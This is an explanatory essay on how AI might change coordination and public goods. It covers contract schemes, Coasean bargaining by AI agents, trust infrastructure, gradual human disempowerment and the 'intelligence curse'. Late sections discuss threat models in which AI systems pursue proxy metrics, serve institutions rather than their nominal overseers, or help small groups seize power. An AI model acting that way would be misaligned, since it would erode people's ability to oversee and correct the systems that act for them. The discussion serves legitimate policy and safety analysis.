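A bigger population can make the contract more likely to succeed, because each person gets more benefit per dollar paid. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% of private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, each person would still get $900 of benefit per dollar paid, yet the contract almost never succeeds; Forethought puts the chance at 0.001%, although its equation appears to give about 0.1%. In the example with ten billion people, a 90% contract would give each signatory only $1.80 of benefit per dollar paid, so it would almost certainly fail.

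Some economists have proposed paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but not to people who expect the contract to succeed without them. Another proposal, quadratic funding, attracts donors by matching their gifts, but it isn't clear who would supply the matching money without taxes.

Advanced technology could add a new way to free-ride. Suppose an organiser can tell what people value and offers a deal to fund a shared good only to those who would accept it. Someone who expects this could alter their own mind so that they no longer care about the good. The organiser would leave them out, and the others would pay for what that person originally wanted. Since everyone has the same incentive, they might all stop caring, leaving nobody to accept the deal.

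The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. Changing one's values would then backfire. But this works only if the organiser promises before people change their values, so each side would race to commit first. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution. The problem is more speculative than ordinary free-riding, because it requires people who can rewrite their own values and organisers who can inspect them.

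### A theorem about staying out

Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, generalized the pessimism about contracts. Since the 1970s, economists had designed schemes that lead participants to fund the right amount of a public good, but they assumed that everybody had to take part. Saijo and Yamato let people decide first whether to join, and those who stayed out could still enjoy whatever the others bought.

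In one of their examples, Ann and Ben (the names are added here) have 3 and 4 units of money. Ann's satisfaction is x + 2 ln y and Ben's is x + 3 ln y, where x is the money each keeps and y is the amount of the public good. If both join a standard scheme, Ann pays 2 and Ben pays 3, so y is 5 and Ann's satisfaction is 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.2. If Ann stays out, she keeps all her money and Ben still pays 3, so her satisfaction is 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.2. If Ann joins, Ben also does better by staying out, with about 6.1 instead of 5.8.

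Getting everyone to join is harder in larger groups. Saijo and Yamato calculated how much harder for people who like to spend a fixed fraction of their money on themselves. In a group of two, the person with the smallest contribution stays out if that fraction is more than half. The threshold falls to 2.9% in a group of ten and about 0.01% in a group of a thousand. Saijo and Yamato also showed that no scheme in a broad class, including many that don't aim for the ideal amount of the good, can guarantee that everyone will want to take part.

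The theorem assumes that people know each other's wealth and preferences, and Saijo and Yamato left open what happens when they don't. It also assumes that anyone can produce the public good. If only the organiser could produce it, and would cancel the project unless everyone joined, voluntary participation could work. In experiments, cooperation emerged where the theory predicted none, partly because people were spiteful towards those who stayed out.

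The good in the theorem can also be supplied in any quantity, so losing one contributor reduces it only a little. According to Nishimura and Shinohara (2006), efficient participation can be an equilibrium when a project is all-or-nothing. If a dam needs every village's money, no village can expect the others to build it without its share. But Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson, as summarised by Saijo and Yamato, found that the efficient outcome can collapse if taking part has even a very small cost. AI might have to make agreements almost free for this route to be reliable.

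Forethought points out that the proof covers only some one-time schemes. A better scheme might work if people met repeatedly and could see who had paid before. States and firms usually deal with each other more than once, but Forethought has spent less time looking for schemes for repeated dealings.

Another, more exotic proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason alike, someone who funds a shared good has evidence that the others are doing the same. This gives them a reason not to free-ride, since free-riding would be evidence that the others were free-riding too. The reasoning would apply even to a single ruler. But it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, and on people being willing to act on that theory.

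### People who give a fixed share

The jump from nothing to 99 trillion dollars depends on people moving nearly all their money into the shared good once the agreement makes it 10 billion times cheaper for each of them. Forethought acknowledges that people today don't behave like this. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give away a much larger share of their income. They act as if they had set aside a fixed share for good causes, regardless of how much good it does.

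For such people, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth changes total spending on the shared good. If everyone in the example gave 3%, roughly what Barnett's typical household gives, the shared good would get 3 trillion dollars with or without an agreement. If AI made everyone ten times richer, it would get 30 trillion, so on this assumption growth alone would do some good.

Studies of tax deductions, which make it cheaper to give a dollar to charity, suggest that people respond to price, at least when the saving is their own. Brunner cites estimates that a 1% rise in this price reduces giving by between 0.85% and 4.97%, and his own estimate for public radio is 3.67%. People who spent a fixed share of their income on charity would reduce their giving by 1%. However, donors see a deduction on their own tax bill, and news that a charity has become more effective or that strangers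 will match a gift may affect them much less.

Forethought expects the pattern to change when people are extremely rich, because they would soon meet the wants that can be fully satisfied and spend the rest of their money on others. Forethought also describes a person as a bargain between a selfish part and a moral part. If extra money loses value for the selfish part but not for the moral part, the moral part gets a growing share as the person gets richer. There is little evidence for either argument yet, and Forethought says it is very unsure what people's preferences will look like.

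### How much people have in common

Agreements to fund shared goods also require people to share some of their values but not all of them. People with no moral aims in common would have nothing to make a deal about, and if everyone wanted exactly the same things, they would pay for them without a deal.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expects people's values to converge only to a limited degree. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any goal, so two people can agree on all three and still have quite different ultimate goals.

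Partial agreement can also favour the wrong group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation at 1% of a dollar spent on private projects, and a dollar spent on humanity at 0.01%. An agreement with a billion fellow nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to that person. An agreement with all 10 billion people is worth only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million, so the nationalist chooses the national one. In a world of rival states, the national project might well be a missile defence, and better coordination within each country could then worsen relations between countries.

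Once people can coordinate, what they agree on may matter more than how generous they are. Forethought mentions that people might unite to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, though it thinks most people's values are not directly opposed. Groups with a common cause are also easier to threaten, because an enemy can threaten something they all care about.

### Taxes, and who would collect them

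Forethought concludes that governments should tax people and spend the money on shared goods that voters choose. In the example with ten billion people, everyone would vote for a tax of 9,900 dollars each, because it would raise each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. A tax also makes it pointless to stop caring about the good, since everybody pays anyway, but some people end up paying for things they don't want. Social pressure is gentler but probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Friedman also thought it could suffice only in small communities.

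Christiano defended taxes on similar grounds in *Moral public goods*, a reply to the economist David Friedman, who had argued that donations could help the poor as well as taxes do. Christiano thought his own argument supported redistributing something like half of income, rather than nearly all of it. One critic in the comments doubted that many people are generous enough to vote for redistribution but never generous enough to give.

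Taxes may also displace private gifts. In Brunner's data, an extra dollar of government support for public radio reduced private gifts by only about 7.5 cents, although he warns that the true figure could be higher. He also cites a laboratory experiment in which each tax-funded dollar reduced private giving by 71.5 cents when everyone was already contributing, so the tax still raised total spending.

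Taxation is easier to arrange within a country than between countries. Forethought wants power to be spread among many people, but warns against a world of countless independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. The same problem can arise with fewer states. *Moral public goods* suggests that if voters in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, while all of them would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Governments have made some joint efforts, such as the World Bank and the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but no one can force a country to meet the target.

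## The view that AI agents make agreement cheap

Some writers are more hopeful about shared problems. They think many harms persist only because negotiating is too expensive for the people involved, and they expect AI agents to do it for almost nothing. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who developed it using an example about cattle.

### The rancher and the farmer

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that preventing a harm to one person usually harms another. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor and hurt the confectioner, so somebody has to ask which harm is worse. Coase was objecting to the view, held by most economists of his day, that a factory whose smoke harmed its neighbours should pay damages or a tax, or move elsewhere.

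In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, and three destroy 6. A ton is worth $1, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so he still keeps it only if it earns him more than that. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd is the same size either way.

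Sometimes it is cheaper for the victim to change. Suppose the farmer makes a profit of $2 on a field and the cattle do $3 of damage there, which the rancher has to pay for. The rancher can offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, and both are 50 cents better off. They would miss this deal if they simply followed a rule that the rancher pays for damaged crops.

All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". If the transaction costs are higher than the deal is worth, people don't make it, and the original legal rights stay in place. Two neighbours may manage to reach a deal, but smoke can affect a whole town. Coase believed that economists overrated regulation, but he accepted that it might well work better than bargaining when so many people are involved. He also thought that doing nothing was often the cheapest choice.

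### An agent for everyone

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that learns their preferences in detail. An agent might learn, for example, that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, and would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes. The agent obeys the law and its provider's terms of service but is otherwise loyal to its user. Officials write blunt rules because they can't know such details about millions of people, whereas agents could exchange the details in a split second.

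In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent names a price for letting the truck pass, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route.

Krier gives no figures, so these numbers are invented. The truck's quickest route runs down a street with 40 households. A detour past some warehouses, where nobody lives, would cost the company $6 in fuel and the driver's time. On an ordinary day, 38 of the households would accept the fumes for 5 cents each, and the other two, which have children with asthma, would want $1.50 each. That comes to $4.90, so the company pays and the truck drives down the street. On a hot day, those two households have their windows open and want $2.50 each. The total is now $6.90, so the truck takes the detour.

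The table compares this fee with two simpler rules. Each figure is the total cost to everyone, which is either the harm to the residents or the cost of the detour.

| | Ordinary day | Hot day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trucks may always drive through** | $4.90 | $6.90 | $11.80 |
| **Trucks may never drive through** | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| **Trucks pay what residents ask** | $4.90 | $6.00 | $10.90 |

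The fee beats the better of the two simple rules by 90 cents over the two days. That is too little to justify a street meeting, which is why people don't make such deals now. Even with AI agents, the gain would disappear if each of the 41 agents, counting the truck's, spent more than about a cent a day on negotiating.

Agents could also make exceptions. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to the hospital, Krier expects the other agents to charge nothing, or even pay to clear the road. Most payments would go through automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised.

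Krier also expects agents to organise people who are too scattered to bargain today. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price, much as a union does for its members. For questions about what kind of place a neighbourhood should be, he would have the agents vote instead of bid, with one vote per person regardless of wealth.

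### Residents who hold out

On the ordinary day, the residents ask for $4.90 and the company would pay up to $6. An agent that serves its user well might notice the difference and add a dollar to its price. If only one agent does this, its user gains a dollar, but if two do, the total rises to $6.90, which is more than the company would pay, so the truck takes the detour and nobody on the street gets anything.

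Krier's example of this problem is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner to agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the project is worth $1 million to the developer and that each of 20 homeowners would accept $20,000. If one of them demands $700,000 instead, the total comes to $1.08 million and the developer gives up.

His first remedy is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, because padding it may prevent the deal but can't increase the payment. But padding can increase the payment. If everyone has to agree and everyone gets the same, the payment must be at least as high as the highest number entered. A homeowner who enters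 $45,000 raises everyone's payment to $45,000, including their own, and the developer still pays because the total is only $900,000.

The club could fix this by letting the developer name the payment, so that homeowners only answer yes or no. But then an offer of $30,000 each would fail if a single homeowner really needed $35,000, even if there was plenty of money to pay that person more. Economists have proved that, quite generally, bargaining schemes either sometimes reward lying or miss some deals that would have been good for everyone.

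Krier's second remedy is a fee modelled on a Harberger tax, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim. At 2% a year, the homeowner who claims $700,000 would owe $14,000 a year, while one who claims $20,000 would owe $400. Someone only hoping for a windfall would soon lower their price. Homeowners who blocked a project would also have to compensate people who lost out as a result, such as tenants facing higher rents.

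The fee would discourage bluffing, but it is hard to see how it could be voluntary, as Krier hopes these institutions can be. People who plan to hold out won't join a scheme that charges them for it, so the town would have to impose the fee like any other tax. A homeowner who truly wouldn't accept less than $700,000, perhaps because their family had always lived there, would also pay the same fee as one who was bluffing.

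### What Krier leaves to politics

Before anyone can bargain, the law has to settle who starts with which right, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise. Krier would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents would also improve.

The choice affects more than who pays whom. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute his land for very little because he needs cash now. If the factory had started with that right, he couldn't have afforded to buy it. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier accepts that the final outcome can therefore depend on who starts with the right, even when bargaining takes little time or money.

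He is less worried that the rich will have better agents. A billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects agents to become similarly cheap, with public vouchers to help the poor until then. Early tests suggest that differences between agents could matter in the meantime. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with weaker agents lost money to users with stronger ones, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents did badly in asymmetric bargaining tasks. Even with identical agents, a rich family could outbid a poor one for a quiet street.

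Governments are a harder case. The economist Daron Acemoglu has pointed out that whoever holds political power can promise not to abuse it, but no outside court will enforce the promise. Krier replies that agents would make abuses easier to see, by publishing prices and auditing public spending automatically. But a ruler who wanted to break a promise could also stop the audits. States have the same difficulty enforcing promises to each other, and Krier mentions disputes between states only as something agents might "perhaps one day" help with.

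Some harms can't sensibly be priced. A person who wants to release a deadly virus isn't trying to make a deal, so Krier leaves such threats to the state. He also relies on the state to run the courts that enforce contracts. He wants a leaner state, but he criticises people who think AI will make it unnecessary.

### Crowded markets and hidden prices

Agents could change ordinary markets well before they settle disputes about fumes. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if people used AI agents to search, negotiate and buy. Because an agent costs little to run, it could compare every flat in a city, or start bargaining with many landlords at once for a summer rental a year and a half away.

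Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions from it. If all applicants' agents asked every question the law allows, the employer would learn nothing about any applicant from the questions.

AI agents would also make some better ways of matching people practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure for matching two groups, such as applicants and employers, so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Everyone has to rank their options, which a person can't realistically do for thousands of jobs but an agent that knows the person's preferences could do easily.

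Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, including congestion. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 200 vacancies. If each person has the energy to write five applications, a vacancy attracts 25 on average. If each person's agent sends 100, it attracts 500. Employers then have twenty times as many applications to read for the same number of jobs, and less idea who is really interested.

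A reader commenting on Krier's essay made a similar point. Some transaction costs are useful because people who accept them show that they care or that they are able. Spending an evening on a job application, for example, shows an employer interest or ability that sending an automatic one doesn't. The same problem affects one of Krier's examples, an airline that can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one. He expects agents to convey how much the issue matters to each passenger, but an agent acting in its user's interest has good reason to exaggerate.

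Shahidi and colleagues think websites and platforms will respond by making some actions expensive again, for instance by charging for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. Charges can reduce the volume of posts and applications, but a small fee deters a poor applicant more than a rich one, whereas an evening's work takes the same time from both. Requiring proof of identity or of a medical condition would avoid this problem, but people would have to give up some privacy.

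Sellers may also respond by hiding their prices, for example behind complicated conditions. Price differences mostly persisted after the internet made it easy to compare shops, although many economists had predicted they would disappear. If agents reveal exactly what their users want, sellers can set a separate price for each customer, which may help some customers and exploit others.

How well an agent serves its user depends largely on who provides it. A shopping site may offer visitors an agent, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to the shoes people borrow at a bowling alley. Such an agent is convenient but may steer customers towards whatever earns the site the most. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on their work, Rothschild warns that large platforms could also refuse to let outside agents communicate with the businesses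 they host. Transaction costs would then stay high, however good the agents were, because the platforms profit from them.

### The tools agents would need

A personal agent can negotiate with the delivery company, but it can't see whether the truck took the detour. It needs a sensor that both sides trust and a way to make the company pay. Nora Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), which she wrote with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, concentrates on these requirements. It divides transaction costs into four kinds and proposes infrastructure to reduce each.

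| Cost | What makes it hard | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Finding out what is true and what each option would lead to | Shared databases, prediction markets, networks of sensors |
| **Deliberation** | Working out what one actually wants | AI that asks people about their preferences and helps them reflect |
| **Bargaining** | Finding terms that everyone accepts | Negotiation software that is hard to manipulate |
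| **Monitoring and enforcement** | Making sure that everyone keeps the deal | Secure hardware, sensors that reveal tampering |

People would also need ways to check the agents' own work, since even a well-aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction or be sabotaged. In *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, a paper for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia and Ammann (2026) call trust the bottleneck and ask for scientific and institutional work on it.

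Forethought has sketched six tools of this kind, roughly in order of how soon people could build them. In the first, an AI would help a group of 3 to 300 people make a decision. It would interview everyone privately, work out where they agree and disagree, propose a next step and revise it as people complain. In the second, each side would have its own AI negotiator, and a neutral AI would hear both sides' secrets and look for a deal without revealing them.

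Another tool would settle disputes. The parties would name an AI adjudicator in their contract. If they had a dispute, it would collect the records, hear both sides, explain its decision and release money from escrow. The loser could pay for a more thorough review, and eventually for a human one. Forethought also imagines software that searches for people who could help each other but have never met, and software that compares a public body's internal records with its public statements. Such a check might have helped in Britain, where the Post Office's faulty accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

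The last tool matters most for agreements between rivals. One party lets an AI auditor read its confidential files, and the auditor answers a few agreed questions for the other party, then deletes the files. A state could use this to show that it was complying with an arms treaty without revealing where its weapons are. Forethought considers this technically difficult, because a dishonest party could show the auditor fake files. The auditor might need cameras, robots or interviews with staff to check what it was told.

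Better coordination can harm people outside the group that is coordinating. Companies could use the same tools to fix prices, and a small group could use them to plan a coup. Forethought also worries that people may behave less decently once software enforces promises that used to depend on a good reputation. It still favours building the tools carefully, because it expects people to build them anyway and thinks developers of powerful AI may be unable to slow down together without them.

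### Who would stay out

In the delivery example, residents could charge the truck because they had the right to clean air. Suppose instead that the company has the right to drive through. On the hot day, the detour is worth $6.90 to the residents and costs the company $6, so the residents should be able to pay the company to take it. The two families with asthmatic children would pay up to $5 between them. The company wants slightly more than $6, so at least 21 of the other 38 households must contribute their 5 cents.

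Everyone breathes the same air whether or not they pay, so each of the 38 would rather be one of the 17 who don't have to pay. An obedient agent would tell its user to stay out as long as enough others were likely to join. If more than 21 join, any one of them can leave without losing the detour. If exactly 21 join, nobody can leave without losing it, but the 23 paying households then gain less than 5 cents in total, or about a fifth of a cent each. A cost of a quarter of a cent for taking part would make them give up. Krier expects agents to cut the cost of a deal from thousands of dollars to pennies, but even a penny per household would be too much here.

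When many people share a harm, who starts with the right affects the result, unlike in the case of the rancher and the farmer. Giving those people the right encourages some of them to hold out, and giving it to the polluter encourages some of them to free-ride.

A tiny cost of taking part is enough to undo the residents' deal. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) describes this kind of fragility. But people may cooperate more than the theory predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) had volunteers choose whether to take part and then bargain over a public good, the groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than predicted, particularly when there were more players. It isn't clear that AI agents would be as generous as the volunteers. An agent told to save money would work out that it needn't pay the 5 cents that a person might pay out of neighbourliness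 without thinking.

Some deals fail even if everyone joins the negotiations and negotiating is free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that replace workers with AI when those workers are also their customers. Suppose there are ten firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm $20,000 a year. The worker then spends $35,000 a year less on the ten firms' products, so each firm loses $3,500 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker is $16,500 better off, and the other nine lose $31,500 between them. If all ten firms replace a worker, each ends up $15,000 a year worse off.

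(These figures are invented but follow the model's structure.) Each firm does best by replacing its workers whatever the others do, so it would also do best by breaking a promise not to. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that bargaining can't solve the problem and that only a tax on automation, the kind of remedy Coase had criticised, can. The result holds only if displaced workers don't soon find equally good jobs. An enforceable contract might also hold the ten firms to their promise, but competition law might forbid it, and an eleventh firm could refuse to sign.

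### Coalitions worth joining

Ammann proposes making cooperation so rewarding that few would want to stay out. She imagines coalitions of people and AI systems whose members understand the world and their own interests, bargain efficiently, and can use technology to check whether others are keeping their word. Such a coalition can use part of what it gains for defences that make it harder to attack, and part for benefits that attract new members. As it grows, it can put more into both.

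Ammann thinks the same technology would make free-riding less and less feasible. That is plausible for benefits that a coalition can keep from outsiders, such as access to its markets, but less so for clean air or research that makes everyone safer from epidemics, because detecting who hasn't paid doesn't make them pay. A coalition could get around this by trading only with those who help pay for clean air. Outsiders would then join if the trade was worth more to them than their share of the cost, but the coalition would have to be willing to turn away those who didn't pay.

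She accepts that the rich may gain most from trade, but argues that this could be tolerable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both amounts double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This growth would help Bob if he wants medicine or a bigger house, but it wouldn't help much if he were bidding against Alice for a home on a quiet street, because she could still offer twice as much.

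The plan also depends on the offence-defence balance. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, a coalition has to use everything it has to protect itself and has nothing left to attract others. Ammann guesses the world favours defence, partly because a powerful AI could find plenty of unclaimed resources in space instead of fighting over Earth's, but she admits this is hard to know. Her coalitions also need AI systems that are at least roughly aligned, and time to build the infrastructure before something goes badly wrong. They would fail if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that actor could take what it wanted without making a deal.

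## The view that people lose influence once they are not needed

Most people's bargaining power comes from their work, which employers want to pay for and governments want to tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without people's labour, taxes, military service and attention. AI could end that dependence without anyone planning it. They call the result gradual disempowerment, and think it could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

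On this view, people influence large systems in two ways. They have explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and they have implicit influence because the systems need their participation. For example, a government that wants an unpopular war needs soldiers to fight it and workers to make the shells. If drones fight and robots run the factories, voters can still remove the government at the next election, but soldiers and workers can no longer stop the war by staying at home.

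The argument doesn't require today's institutions to treat people especially well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that they produce wars and pollution. But over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people lose their wages first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that workers earn $60 of every $100 of a country's income and property owners receive the other $40. If AI then takes over all the work and doubles total income, the owners receive the whole $200. A family that owns nothing has nothing to spend, so companies have no reason to make what it wants. People also lose their part in business decisions as AI replaces managers, and firms that spend nothing on people's needs may outcompete the rest.

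Until now, a group whose beliefs led its members to starve or stop working lost ground to other groups, so the cultural beliefs that survived were mostly ones that let people survive and work. Once AI does the work, a group's economy would keep growing even if the group adopted ruinous beliefs. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. Media companies might use it to make their content more addictive, and the same techniques could later sway elections.

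The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Human decisions might come to look like an inefficiency or a security risk. The state could then work very efficiently while citizens had hardly any part in running it.

When people lose influence in one system, they find it harder to keep it in the others. Families without wages can't pay for newspapers, unions or election campaigns, while AI companies can pay for lobbyists. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has good reason to listen to them. If films and news programmes also present human judgement as slow and amateurish, fewer voters will object.

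Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, wrote the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He asks why three systems that start out in fairly good shape wouldn't keep each other that way. One of the paper's authors answered that they could just as easily push each other in the wrong direction. Neither argument shows which direction is more likely, but the best reason to expect the wrong one is that AI would replace human work in all three systems at about the same time, so none would still depend on people enough to correct the others.

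### Why obedient AI does not prevent it

80,000 Hours describes how people could lose influence even if every AI does what it is told. A financial firm buys AI that trades better than people do, and its rivals have to follow. Politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials want to change a public service but no longer understand the systems that run it. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, and anyone who reverses one alone loses out, as a state would if it stopped building missiles while its neighbour carried on.

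The AI systems would also pursue measures of success, such as profits or viewing time, that don't quite match what is good for people. Companies do this already, but AI could do it far more effectively.

Many of the most important AI systems would belong to institutions rather than people. In his response to Davidson, Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, not the people nominally in charge of it, whom he compares to the British king. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but he no longer has a say in the taxes or can spend the proceeds. If the US government's AI were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, but if it were loyal to the government as a whole, officials might end up approving its decisions as a formality.

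A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later British monarchs gave up what remained after seeing the king of France executed. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, but it still shows that someone can keep a title and an income without deciding anything.

Davidson wonders why officials wouldn't notice the change and adjust the AI's goals. He adds that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Part of the disagreement is about how good alignment has to be. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson would worry much more about other dangers from AI like that. This scenario assumes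 alignment close to what Kulveit describes, so they disagree about its outcome.

### Governments that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling.

Schools are an example of the first reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government spends $150,000 on educating a child, who then pays $400,000 more in tax over a lifetime than they would have paid without schooling. The government gains $250,000. If AI does all the jobs and AI companies pay the taxes, the same education still costs $150,000 but brings in no extra tax. Parents may still want schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

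Some governments, called rentier states, already depend less on their citizens because they live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on citizens' work. Drago and Laine think AI resembles oil because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and its owners can get rich without employing many people. They call the resulting loss of interest in ordinary people the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

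Proponents of this view expect AI to weaken citizens' influence more than oil wealth does. An oil state still needs drillers, clerks and soldiers, and it has a reason to train its people for when the oil runs out. AI could replace those workers, and it won't run out as oil does.

Oil states differ widely, however, in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising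 built welfare states, and most who felt safe did not.

Researchers disagree about how far the resource curse extends. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power for longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked it to the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political effects may be limited to certain places or periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Menaldo goes further and blames weak institutions for the harm. He argues that badly governed countries fall back on mining and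 drilling because they have failed to develop anything else, and that oil helps them.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

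Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They say we will know the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, and the two countries are very different. The source of a government's revenue is therefore a poor warning sign by itself.

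This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine make. Money that doesn't depend on citizens helps rulers whom citizens already can't control, while established democracies have mostly coped with it. But even Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work. No country has yet done without its workers, so the history of oil can't show whether democracy would survive that.

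### Votes and property without work

People can have influence without a job. Pensioners vote, and shareholders live on dividends. Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the proceeds.

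Davidson admits that only a small fraction of people own much capital. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands, and thinks this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power if alignment is solved. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but people without savings would lose their influence in either case.

Kulveit answers that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would need the state more than they do now. Davidson finds this puzzling because property already depends completely on the state. Another of the paper's authors explains that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same author points out that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their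 advisers.

Voters could also demand a basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that this would be easy to get, because governments are short of money and a country that taxed its AI companies heavily might fall behind its rivals. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that inequality had fallen sharply because of total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever because of deliberate policy. Even with a basic income, they expect something like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change anything, and where someone might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

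David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, worries about the politics of such a country. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that many citizens would become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. They might also have to compete for public sympathy with virtual beings that seemed more deserving. The resources that keep one person alive could perhaps run millions of these beings, and people might come to see a "legacy human" as a waste.

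Davidson thinks that people with money would also keep control of culture, since they would choose what to watch and read. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would copy the people who were doing well. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want in the first place. As an example, he says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than their owners. A reader is more hopeful, arguing that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because no one on the king's side was as witty, but that AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if 99% of AI writers argued for giving power to AI, the other 1% might write just as well and have the more attractive message.

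### Advisers who tell the truth

Davidson finds it hard to imagine how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI. It would tell them what was about to happen, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking the deal.

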